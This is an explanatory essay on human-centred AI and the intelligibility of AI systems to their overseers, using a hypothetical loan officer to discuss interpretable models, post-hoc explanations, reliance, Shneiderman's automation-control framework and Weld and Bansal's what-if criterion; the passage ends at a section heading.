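# Human-centred AI and the problem of making AI systems intelligible to the people who oversee them

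## What it means for an AI system to be intelligible

Human-centred AI is an approach to building artificial intelligence whose supporters hold that people should be able to understand and control the systems they work with. It draws heavily on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Much of it concerns intelligibility, the degree to which particular people can understand and monitor a system well enough to achieve their goals. Intelligibility matters in practice because hospitals, banks and offices now give AI output to their staff, most of whom have never studied AI, and expect them to catch its mistakes.

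### A loan officer and a score

In a hypothetical case, a roofer asks a regional bank for $20,000 to buy a second van. The bank's credit model, a program that estimates from past loans how likely an applicant is to repay, scores him 41 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. The loan officer's screen shows the score and three reasons for it: irregular monthly income, only fourteen months at his current address, and a credit card close to its limit. She can let the refusal stand or overrule it. She knows that roofers earn little in January and has seen his signed contract to re-roof a school, but she doesn't know whether the model already allows for seasonal work.

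The officer is both the system's operator, who runs it day to day, and its overseer, who monitors it and steps in when something is wrong. In her branch, as in many workplaces, the operator is the only overseer. She would like to know what score the model would give if the same yearly income had arrived in twelve equal parts, a what-if question that the technical literature calls a counterfactual. If she can't find out, she relies on her mental model, which is her own picture of how the system behaves. Based on a few hundred earlier scores, she thinks it is harsh on the self-employed and sound on everyone else, but she may be wrong.

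Suppose a year later the bank gives the officer an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with the help of tools such as a browser. The agent fetches the roofer's tax records, emails him about a missing statement, runs the credit model and drafts the refusal. She now has to check a trace, the record of plans, actions and reasons that an agent shows its user. The trace runs to several pages, for a decision that used to fit on one screen.

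### Why a learned model is hard to read

Nobody at the bank wrote the rule that produced the 41. A learned model gets its behaviour from training, in which a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the outcomes of past loans as closely as possible. Training produces only these numbers, without reasons for them.

How badly this matters depends on the form of the model. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum:

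score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is a fixed weight, and b is a starting value. If irregular income lowers the score by 15 points, it does so for every applicant, and the officer can work out that without it the roofer would have scored 56 and passed. In a neural network, or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of one fact depends on the values of the others. Irregular income might lower one applicant's score by 15 points and not affect another's, so there is no single weight to look up. Thirty inputs make 435 pairs that could interact, and larger groups could interact too.

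Weld and Bansal (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that models of text, sound and images combine millions of features in nonlinear ways, so people cannot simulate them. Looking inside a deep network is of limited help, because nobody knows in advance what its intermediate quantities represent.

A model can also be unintelligible for commercial reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that is proprietary. If the officer's bank bought its model from a vendor that keeps the formula secret, the model would be as opaque to her as a neural network, even if it were six lines of arithmetic.

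### Where the word comes from

The word "intelligibility" predates the current wave of machine learning. In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards (2001) applied it to context-aware systems, such as buildings that sense who is in which room and route calls accordingly. They argued that designers must build such systems to show people "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". In their most everyday example, a thermostat displays the temperature it is set to maintain, so a person in a hot room who sees a reasonable setting can deduce that the air conditioning has broken. If the thermostat were hidden, the equipment might run just as well, but its owner would lose this way of telling when it had broken.

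They wanted this because they doubted that designers could ever encode everything relevant about people. A system cannot reliably sense whether someone has just come back from a jog and finds her usual setting too warm. Similarly, the school contract is not in the credit model's data, and only the officer can take it into account. To do so sensibly, she needs some grasp of what the score already includes. Rudin raises this difficulty about black boxes in general, since it is very hard to judge how far an outside fact should change a number without seeing what went into it.

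The second source is regulatory. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of a High-Level Expert Group, make transparency one of seven requirements. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, follow the group in breaking transparency into three parts:

- Traceability: those who develop or deploy a system document their goals, definitions, design choices and assumptions.
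- Communication: they are open about where they use machine learning and about its limitations.
- Intelligibility: the people with a stake in the system can understand and monitor its behaviour to the extent their goals require.

A bank could do well on the first two and fail the third if it kept excellent records and told every customer that software scores applications, but its loan officer could not tell what the score of 41 means.

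The expert group calls the third part "explainability", and other writers call it "interpretability". Wortman Vaughan and Wallach observe that people often use these words interchangeably with "intelligibility", and that researchers have not agreed on definitions. They choose "intelligibility" because it stresses the understanding of particular people, whose needs they take as the starting point. Rudin contrasts the other two words, using "interpretable" for a model that people can follow as it stands and "explainable" for machine learning that adds a second model to account for a black box. It is clearest to use "interpretable" to describe a model and "intelligible" to describe a relation between a system and a person. The same scorecard can then be intelligible to the officer but not to the roofer.

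### Readable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read its workings directly. Some are point systems that a decision maker can memorise. Others, called generalized additive models, replace each fixed weight with a curve, so that a reader can see on a graph how risk changes with age, for example, and then add up the contributions. US law (the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act) requires lenders to explain credit decisions, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach report that the industry has therefore relied mainly on models simple enough to serve as their own explanation. By their account, the invented bank with its unreadable model would be the exception.

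A post-hoc explanation accounts for a complex model's output after the fact, usually by means of a simpler model. The well-known technique LIME, as Weld and Bansal describe it, works roughly as follows. It generates many slightly altered copies of the case in question and runs them through the complex model. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the simple model to the user as the explanation. A technique like this could have produced the three reasons on the officer's screen.

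Such an explanation is local, meaning that it concerns one output. Weld and Bansal compare local explanation to a doctor giving a patient the specific reasons for a diagnosis without passing on everything she knows about medicine. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The roofer probably wants a local explanation, but an officer who suspects that the model is unfair to all seasonal workers needs a global one, which even many local explanations may never provide.

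The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. A faithful explanation reports what produced the output, while a plausible one only has to sound right. An explanation can predict the model's outputs well and still be unfaithful, because an explanatory model may reach the same answers from different facts. Rudin makes this point about correlated features, and it also applies to the bank. Suppose the credit model relies on the age of the applicant's oldest account and does not use addresses. In this bank's records, people who have moved recently also tend to have newer accounts. An explanatory model fitted to those records could match most of the scores using time at address, and the officer's screen would then show "fourteen months at current address" as a reason. The officer knows that the roofer moved to look after his father, so she sensibly discounts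 that reason and overrules the refusal, although time at address played no part in the score.

Some researchers have deliberately aimed for plausible explanations. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) describes "rationales", which imitate what a person would say when asked "why did you do that?" Researchers collect explanations from people performing a similar task, then train a neural network to turn the system's internal state into sentences like theirs. These rationales promoted feelings of trust, rapport and comfort among non-experts operating autonomous systems. Comfort is useful to an overseer only if it drops when the system is wrong. Riedl leaves open when it is appropriate to layer one black box on top of another.

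Weld and Bansal think that, for complex models, making an explanation easy to follow almost always conflicts with making it faithful, because a complete trace of a large network's computation would be far too long to understand and any simplification gives up some faithfulness.

### Relying on a system the right amount

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In the handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) treats complementary performance as a goal for designers and lists overreliance among the core problems of generative AI.

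An overseer improves on a model's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose that out of 100 applications the model alone gets 85 right and the officer alone gets 80 (these figures are also invented). If she accepts every score, the pair gets 85 right, and her review adds no accuracy. If she reverses 10 of the model's 15 errors but also 3 of its correct outputs, the pair gets 92, which is complementary performance because it is better than either achieves alone. If she reverses 5 errors and 9 correct outputs, the pair gets 81, which is worse than the model alone. As the model improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that she could reverse by mistake.

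In lending, a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank seldom learns which refusals were mistakes. That makes it hard for anyone to tell the officer whether she is relying on the system appropriately.

### Two kinds of non-expert

The officer is a non-expert only in the sense that she doesn't know AI; she does know lending. A temporary clerk in his first week at any bank, overseeing the system in her place, would lack knowledge of both lending and AI.

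Researchers trained a readable model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with a history of asthma as being at lower risk. Weld and Bansal remark that any physician would find this counter-intuitive, since asthma ought to raise the risk. The likely cause was that asthma patients in the data did well because they received prompt and aggressive treatment. Although the model was highly accurate on its test set, it could have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not yet been treated. A doctor could object to the rule "asthma lowers risk" without knowing any machine learning, but someone without medical knowledge could understand the rule and see nothing wrong with it.

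The case is a little weaker as evidence about overseers than it looks. In Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's account, the people who noticed the oddity were researchers who had time to puzzle over the model's rules. A doctor on a ward with a patient waiting has less time to do this.

Riedl suggests that non-expert operators mostly want remedy, meaning a way to correct a failure or get compensation for it, rather than to inspect a system's inner workings. They therefore need enough information to choose the next step, such as whether a faulty sensor, an incomplete model or biased data caused the failure. This requires less than understanding the model, but it assumes that the operator has noticed the failure or at least suspects one. A person who knows neither AI nor the task has little basis for such a suspicion.

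### What "human-centred" claims

Shneiderman (2020), the best-known advocate of human-centred AI as a design approach, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers can give people a high level of control and a high level of automation at once, and that the purpose of the automation is to amplify people's abilities. Riedl, more broadly, asks designers to treat an AI system as one part of a larger system that includes people, and to build it both to understand people and to help people understand it. Xu calls the approach both a design philosophy and a method, under which humans keep ultimate authority.

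Beyond such statements, the label "human-centred AI" is used loosely. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, reviewed 81 definitions, extracted 78 attributes from them and concluded that there is no consensus. After consulting experts, Pyae cut the list to 26 attributes and asked 120 practitioners to rate each from 1 to 7. "Human values" had the highest mean rating, at 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, with an unusually wide spread of ratings. Neither explainability nor intelligibility is among the 26, and transparency appears only in the definitions of other items. A systematic review by Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025), which aimed to clarify the concept, added a new definition.

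Researchers also disagree about substance. Capel and Brereton reviewed work labelled human-centred AI and found four clusters, one of which was "human teaming with AI", according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). Shneiderman denies that computers are teammates or collaborators, while Xu allows that they may be both tools and collaborators as long as a human leads. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) questions whether "human-centred" adds anything to "AI". Guest defines AI as a relationship in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour, so all AI already involves humans, who are often hidden. For Guest, the useful question is whether a given system enhances, replaces or displaces people's skills.

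So readers can learn very little from the label, which a vendor can attach to almost anything. It is more useful to test the narrower claim that designers can make AI systems intelligible enough for ordinary overseers to control them. People who accept this claim and people who doubt it disagree on four questions. Can an explanation of a complex model be faithful enough to act on? Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes, or mainly make them more willing to accept its output? Do people keep control when an agent works in many steps and leaves them a trace to read? And can people judge work they lack the expertise to do themselves?

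## Shneiderman's case for high automation under human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks many engineers never try to combine high automation with high human control because they believe that more of one means less of the other. He traces this belief to a list that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978.

### The ten levels of automation

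Sheridan and Verplank ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can divide up a decision. From lowest to highest:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
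7. It acts and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts and reports only if someone asks.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to report.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The loan officer's screen works at about level 5, because a refusal goes out only if she approves it. If the bank sent every refusal at five o'clock unless she objected, the system would be at level 6.

Shneiderman calls the list "mind-limiting". A designer who uses it picks a point on a single line, where more automation means less human control. Sheridan and others later divided automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), but Shneiderman thinks full automation remained the implied goal. He finds the same trade-off in the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars. His own textbook used to teach it too. In his lecture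 slides *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) contrasts the textbook's first edition (1986), which referred to "balancing" automation and human control, with its sixth (2016), which referred to "ensuring" human control while increasing automation.

Sheridan may not be to blame for the idea that high automation conflicts with human control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report on military teams of people and machines, treats that idea as a misreading of the levels of automation. Under what Sheridan called supervisory control, a person sets the goals, watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

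The wording of the list gives some support to both sides. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer does the same work, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about it. So the list already mixes how much of the work the computer does with how much control the person has over it, and Shneiderman proposes to separate the two.

### Two axes instead of one

He published his framework in 2020 and expanded it in a book two years later. It has one axis for human control and another for computer automation:

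| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Elevators, digital cameras, and complex tasks that nobody yet understands well |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

Shneiderman wants most systems to combine high human control with high automation, but he makes exceptions. People play the piano for the pleasure of mastering it, so automating it would defeat the purpose. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, so it must work without human control. He accepts such devices only if designers test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use.

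He also marks danger zones at the outer edges of the diagram. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS system relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. By his account, the designers believed that the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override.

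"Excessive automation" is an odd name for what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. If Boeing had used two sensors for MCAS and told the pilots about the system, the aircraft would have been just as automated and probably much safer. The pilots were experts and could override the system, but their mental model of the aircraft didn't include the part that was failing.

Under excessive human control, people can make deadly mistakes because nothing stops them. The usual remedy is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an unsafe action. On a jet, for example, the reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman thinks people should regard most "human mistakes" as design failures.

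### Four designs for a painkiller pump

His fullest worked example is patient-controlled analgesia, which lets people in severe pain give themselves medication. He sketches a design for each quadrant.

A morphine drip bag, which has little automation and allows little human control, delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. A more automated machine could vary the dose by time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. But it would still lack the most important information, because no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels.

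If the designers add control instead, the patient squeezes a trigger whenever she wants more. She could then overdose, so the pump needs an interlock. It ignores the trigger for a lockout period of 6 to 10 minutes after each dose to prevent a dangerous burst, and it caps the total over one to four hours to prevent a slow build-up. A six-minute lockout allows at most ten doses an hour, or forty in four hours. With a hypothetical four-hour cap of thirty doses, a patient who squeezed at every opportunity would reach the cap in just under three hours and then have to wait.

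In the design Shneiderman prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but machine learning sets the dose from data about her and her disease. She can look up how the pump works and why it limits her medication. Staff in a hospital control centre watch hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures, review the records and collect data for the next model.

### Whether the axes are independent

With the simpler of the last two pumps, the patient decides how much she gets, within the limits. With the advanced one, she asks for more and an algorithm decides how much, so she has lost control of that decision to the machine, as the old single line would predict. Shneiderman can still rate human control as high because the staff in the control centre have gained some, but his vertical axis doesn't distinguish their control from the patient's.

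The case that automation and human control are independent is stronger where a task has layers. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), Shneiderman describes an aircraft on which automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change plans hour by hour, and managers schedule maintenance week by week. A homeowner likewise chooses a temperature and leaves the thermostat to hold it. More automation at the fast layer gives people better control at the slow one. Within a single layer, though, more automation still tends to mean less human control. Among the tasks involved in driving, he gives the human full control around emergency vehicles and says that parking can be highly automated.

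Controlling the slow layer is enough if mistakes show up there, as they do when a homeowner feels cold. The loan officer is worse off because she sets no goals for the credit model and may never see the consequences of a wrong score.

Measurement can't yet settle such cases because, as Shneiderman concedes, researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Meanwhile, people who accept his framework classify the same things differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts a word processor with a spell-checker under low automation and low control, whereas Shneiderman's slides give spelling correction as an example of a "supertool", his word for powerful technology that leaves its user in charge. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats the whole quadrant of high autonomy and low control as a problem, which would make the airbag a problem too. Xu calls the two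 mixed quadrants "over-automation" and "over-control", which are names for failures, although Shneiderman puts pacemakers in the first and pianos in the second. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls the framework "programmatic" and tries to explain how high automation and high control can coexist.

A NATO working group, which the National Academies cite, came closer to a usable test. It concluded that a person has meaningful control only if she can choose freely, can change what the system does, has time to do so, understands the situation and the system well enough, and can predict how the system will behave. The loan officer can overrule the score and usually has time to, but she can't predict how the model will score a seasonal worker. So she lacks meaningful control by the NATO test, even though a designer who looked only at her buttons would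 rate her control as high.

### Interface principles

To give people that kind of understanding, Shneiderman relies first on the interface. He wants it to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, and he offers six rules that he calls the Prometheus Principles:

- Controls work consistently, so that people can form, express and revise their intentions.
- The display continuously shows the objects and actions of interest.
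- Actions are quick, incremental and reversible.
- Every action produces informative feedback.
- Indicators show progress.
- A report confirms completion.

An elevator follows most of these principles. The call button lights up to show that the passenger's request has registered. A display shows which floor the car has reached, and a tone and the opening doors confirm its arrival. Algorithms that the passenger never sees move the cars to suit the time of day, and safety systems keep the doors shut between floors. Firefighters and furniture movers can override the automatic controls.

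A phone camera previews the picture, sets the aperture and focus by itself, and lets the user crop or brighten the result afterwards. If it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, a user who knows how can tap the person to refocus. Shneiderman describes a user who lacked this kind of knowledge in his and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), the printed version of a debate. Alan Wexelblat photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all the pictures were unusable because Wexelblat didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining this, and suggested that Wexelblat and the manufacturer might share the rest.

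Elevators and cameras have a large advantage over a credit model because their users can see whether the result is right. A passenger who wanted the fifth floor can tell when she is on the fourth. The loan officer could have a screen that followed all six principles and still not know whether 41 was the right score. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports a related complaint from critics that cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots are too simple to test Shneiderman's view.

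### Preventing surprise instead of explaining it

Shneiderman doesn't expect much from post-hoc explanations like the three reasons on the officer's screen. On the podcast Experiencing Data, he said he hadn't seen many success stories and it took him a long time to find even one good interface for presenting such explanations. He would rather prevent the confusion that makes people ask for an explanation. His examples are Amazon's checkout and the tax program TurboTax, which take people through a complicated process in steps and let them go back and make changes.

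For loans, he proposes a "prospective" interface, which people explore before anyone makes a decision. The roofer might move a slider for the loan amount, see how his score changes, and learn that he would pass at $14,000 before the bank refused him $20,000. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) highlights the book's emphasis on sliders as a way for people to see how a recommendation depends on different factors.

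This would be a real improvement for the roofer, but a learned model has no steps to show him as TurboTax does. TurboTax can present the tax rules one at a time because people wrote them. If the model has thirty inputs and the roofer tries three sliders, he learns how the score responds for someone who matches him on the other twenty-seven. This local explanation doesn't answer the officer's question about seasonal workers in general.

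### Audit trails, safety culture and outside oversight

A good interface helps one person with one case, but it won't necessarily reveal a fault that appears only across thousands of cases, and it can't stop a company from being careless. Shneiderman therefore adds fifteen recommendations for governing AI, aimed at software teams, the organisations that employ them, and the bodies that oversee an industry.

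Shneiderman argues that software teams should keep audit trails, which are detailed records of what a system did. In a talk, he asked for a "flight data recorder for every robot" (Shneiderman, 2021) so that investigators could work out why a system failed, study near misses and plan maintenance. He thinks managers should build a safety culture by inviting staff to report problems, reviewing failures and publishing the results. He also wants independent oversight from regulators, auditors, insurers and professional bodies. His reason, given on Experiencing Data, is that every company says it checks its own systems well, but an outsider who has examined other companies' systems knows of dangers the insiders have not met.

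Shneiderman thinks such arrangements also make it clear who is responsible. He argues that "there's no such thing as an autonomous device", because somebody always owns it, starts it and notices when it performs badly. The arrangements also ease the burden on the operator. He admits that people lose skills when a machine does the work and struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, problems that Lisanne Bainbridge described as ironies of automation.

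Aviation, Shneiderman's favourite precedent, suits these methods unusually well because nobody can overlook a crash. A bank's audit trail would show whether the loans an officer approved against the system's advice were repaid, but not which of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Tools or teammates

Shneiderman's objection to calling AI a teammate goes back to his debates about software agents with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, at two conferences in 1997. Maes used "agent" for software that learns a user's preferences, takes the initiative and keeps running while the user does other things. One of her group's agents would sell a second-hand CD, asking $12 at first and going no lower than $9 over two months. Maes argued that people would have to delegate because computers were becoming more complex and their users less trained. She also argued that people didn't want to do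 some jobs themselves, and said that she wouldn't fix her own car even if it had a perfect interface for that.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people point at visible objects and see the results at once. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders that had some strange lines in it. His team suspected a bug until they clicked on the lines and found groups of people whom the police had brought in for drug possession on the same day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice this way. His main worry was that calling software intelligent and autonomous suggests that the computer is responsible for what happens.

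Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms beneath the interface as long as the user could still predict what the system would do. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand and bypass an agent, and that they should take responsibility for it. She also said she had concentrated on problems where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, did little harm. Her case for delegation therefore applies less clearly to a nurse or a loan officer.

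Shneiderman has since set out his preferred vocabulary in a book. According to HFES, he recommends supertools over intelligent agents, tele-bots (machines that people operate from a distance) over teammates, control centres over assured autonomy, and active appliances over social robots. He thinks the word "teammate" leads designers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently, and misleads users about what they are getting. Shneiderman (2021) also urged readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human intelligence, creativity and responsibility. His position on intelligence has become much harder to defend since then, though his position on responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the machines are.

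The researchers Shneiderman opposes mean something more modest by "teammate" than he suggests. The National Academies committee says that members of a team depend on one another to reach a common goal. A soldier's gun or map is not a teammate, but a search-and-rescue dog can be, although it doesn't search as a person would. The committee denies that teammates must have equal abilities or authority, and it notes general agreement that a human should be in charge. It acknowledged in 2022 that AI fell well short of being an effective teammate, and it valued the word partly because it points designers to missing abilities, such as backing up a human partner. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) similarly says that an AI teammate should not take over control from a human. McCarthy reports the criticism that people who favour treating AI as a tool confuse a teammate of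 humans, which cooperates with them on a shared problem, with a human teammate, which would have to be as capable as a person.

Other researchers avoid both words and study how well people and machines perform together. In one experiment that McCarthy describes, chemists working alone were correct about 66 per cent of the time and a machine alone about 72 per cent. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data gathering, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, an example of complementary performance.

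*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) raises the most serious objection, for an overseer, to calling AI a "tool". An organisation that thinks of AI as a powerful tool will tend to assume that its functions are reliable, and so set aside no time for staff to question its warnings or discuss its reasoning. Calling it a "teammate" may carry the opposite risk, that people defer to the system as they would to a trusted colleague. An experiment could test this by giving overseers the same system under each name and comparing how many errors they catch.

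### What he says about today's agents

Shneiderman still dislikes the word "agent", even though agents are now far more capable than the ones Maes built. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a March message to his mailing list, Shneiderman (2026) reports an exchange with Chirag Shah, who studies how people seek information. Shneiderman wrote that only people have intentions, and that the term "agent" has "elevated computers to be like a human" and so caused many misconceptions. Shah agreed that AI is strictly speaking a tool, but he preferred "supertool". He thought "just a tool" might understate the stakes, since a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know or reduce their motivation to learn.

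In the same note, Shneiderman proposes adding control panels to systems such as ChatGPT. He counts 25 styles built into ChatGPT that most users don't know about. A panel of goals, styles, tones and formats would remind users of their options, because people recognise an option more easily than they recall it. He expects the panel to make users more ambitious and to clarify that they are responsible for the results.

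That is a sensible improvement to a chatbot, but it wouldn't help the loan officer much. The panel shapes the request and the form of the answer, whereas she needs to check what the agent did in between, such as which tax records it fetched and what it told the roofer. Shneiderman's older ideas look more useful. The bank could keep an audit trail of every action and add an interlock like the pump's to stop the agent from emailing an applicant without her approval.

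Other researchers have returned to a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework, ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without the user's involvement, so more autonomy means less involvement by definition. But it treats capability separately, so developers can build a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

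An agent like that would have both the power and the human control that Shneiderman asks for. But each consultation takes time, and people delegate largely to save time, as Maes did with her car. If the officer's agent takes forty steps to process an application and she approves every one, she has plenty of control but little reason to use the agent. Approving only the last step would save her most of an afternoon, but she would have to trust the agent on the other thirty-nine.

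## Weld and Bansal's case for answering what-if questions

Shneiderman mostly prefers to design systems so that nobody has to ask for an explanation, but Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal, computer scientists at the University of Washington, expect people to keep asking. They want people to understand the model itself, and they propose testing that understanding by seeing whether a person can predict what the model would do if the case were slightly different.

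### Why high accuracy is not enough

Caruana (2017), who works on machine learning at Microsoft, argued in a talk to other researchers that high accuracy is not enough to make a model safe to use. He imagined a hospital with data on a million patients and a model that does extremely well on the test cases. He said the hospital could not safely use the model until a human expert was able to understand and edit it.

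Weld and Bansal give several reasons for thinking the same. One is that training optimises whatever the developers chose to measure, which may not be what they wanted. They quote the researcher Zachary Lipton, who said that a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once. Nobody knows how to specify how much each of those should count against the others, so an algorithm that scores perfectly on its measure may still hire badly.

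The data may also lack an important factor. Training then attributes that factor's influence to the features that correlate with it. If the bank never recorded who does seasonal work, "irregular income" covers both a roofer who has little work in January and a shop that is slowly failing.

Drift is another problem, because test cases normally come from the same period as the training data and don't reflect later changes. Spammers, for instance, rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Weld gave a simpler example of a gap between training and use in an interview with Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*. A classifier trained only on brown and black dogs may be highly confident that a white dog is not a dog, so its confidence doesn't alert the user to the error.

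Understanding also helps people control a system. Someone who knows why her news feed keeps showing her boxing can give it better instructions. Understanding matters for liability too, because a model can make fewer mistakes than people do overall and still make some that no person would. In one demonstration, researchers changed an image of a panda too slightly for anyone to see, and an image recogniser then labelled it a gibbon. If a self-driving car crashes because of such an error, a court will want to know how the error happened.

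Weld and Bansal also list user acceptance as a benefit, because people accept algorithmic decisions more readily when they come with an explanation. This benefit is doubtful for an overseer such as the loan officer, whose job is partly to reject some of those decisions.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Lipton had discussed simulatability, the criterion that a model is interpretable if a person can easily work out its output for a given input. Weld and Bansal prefer a criterion under which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can "reliably modify that response curve". The response curve is the graph of the output against that one feature.

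Weld and Bansal draw on the philosophy of causation to argue that explanations should answer what-if questions. Saying that a short circuit caused a fire implies that, if everything else had been the same but there had been no short circuit, there would have been no fire. An explanation that doesn't help people reason about such imagined cases therefore leaves out the causes.

Predicting how a model's output will change is easier than simulating the model. Anyone who can compute the output can predict a change by computing it twice and subtracting, but someone who can predict a change can't necessarily compute the output. For example, a program might judge whether a film review is favourable by adding up a weight for each of several thousand words. No reader will do that sum in her head, but if "dreadful" has a weight of −3 and "poor" has −1, she can see at once that replacing "dreadful"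 with "poor" raises the score by 2.

This suits the loan officer's job. She doesn't have to be able to reproduce the score of 41 to do it, but she does need to know whether the score would have been higher or lower, and by roughly how much, if the roofer's income had arrived in twelve equal payments.

The second half of the criterion requires more than simulatability. A six-line formula locked by its vendor would pass the simulation test, yet nobody at the bank could modify it. But no bank would let each branch officer change its credit model, and it probably shouldn't. An expert with authority over the model, such as a senior doctor, best fits the criterion. An overseer who can only overrule single cases can satisfy the first half at most.

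### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Weld and Bansal take this from the psychological research that Tim Miller summarised. "Why P?" is nearly always short for "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, but people seldom state the foil.

Their example is a program that labels a picture as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. If someone wonders why it didn't choose a chickadee, the bird's blue colour is a good answer. But the colour doesn't explain why it didn't choose denim trousers, so for that question the program should point to the wings and beak.

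Most explanation systems deal only with two-way choices, such as whether to approve or refuse a loan. A credit model that makes this choice seems to have only one foil, but the roofer may have another in mind. Perhaps the bank lent to his brother-in-law, a plumber whose income is just as irregular. "Irregular income" wouldn't explain the refusal to him, but the credit card close to its limit might. The officer's screen lists the same three reasons whichever comparison the roofer is making.

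### A model that a doctor can read

Where the features are few enough and mean something to people, Weld and Bansal favour models that need no separate explanation. Their main example is the GA2M, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the score and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve, learned from data, that gives one feature's contribution. Each fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of two features together, which a reader can view as a coloured map. If every curve were a straight line and there were no pair terms, this would be the linear model of the first section.

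When the model predicts a probability p, the score y is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) converts the score back to a probability. A score of 0 means 50 per cent, and −2.2 means about 10 per cent.

The table shows an example with an imaginary pneumonia patient. The numbers are illustrative, though the baseline is close to that of a real model described below.

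| Term | Contribution to log-odds of dying |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 80 | +0.2 |
| Fast breathing | +0.6 |
| Age 80 combined with fast breathing | +0.1 |
| Asthma | −0.4 |
| Total | −1.7 |

A total of −1.7 means a 15 per cent risk of death. Suppose normal breathing adds nothing to the total, and the doctor asks what the risk would be if the patient were breathing normally. She can answer this what-if question exactly, by hand. She subtracts the 0.6 for the patient's breathing and also the 0.1 for the combination, which gives −2.4, or a risk of 8 per cent.

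Log-odds take some getting used to. Adding 1 to the score raises a risk of 10 per cent to 23 per cent, but a risk of 50 per cent to 73 per cent. So a reader can state the change in the score without knowing anything else about the patient, but needs the starting risk to state the change in the percentage.

Size is the other difficulty. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, and someone has to look at the map for every pair the model uses. The pneumonia model in Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, kept only ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms. Their second model, which predicted which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. That is too many graphs to read, so for each patient they sorted the terms by their contribution to the prediction. This makes single predictions readable, but loses much of the overview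 that made the smaller model attractive.

### The pneumonia case

The asthma story from the first section happened in two stages, about twenty years apart.

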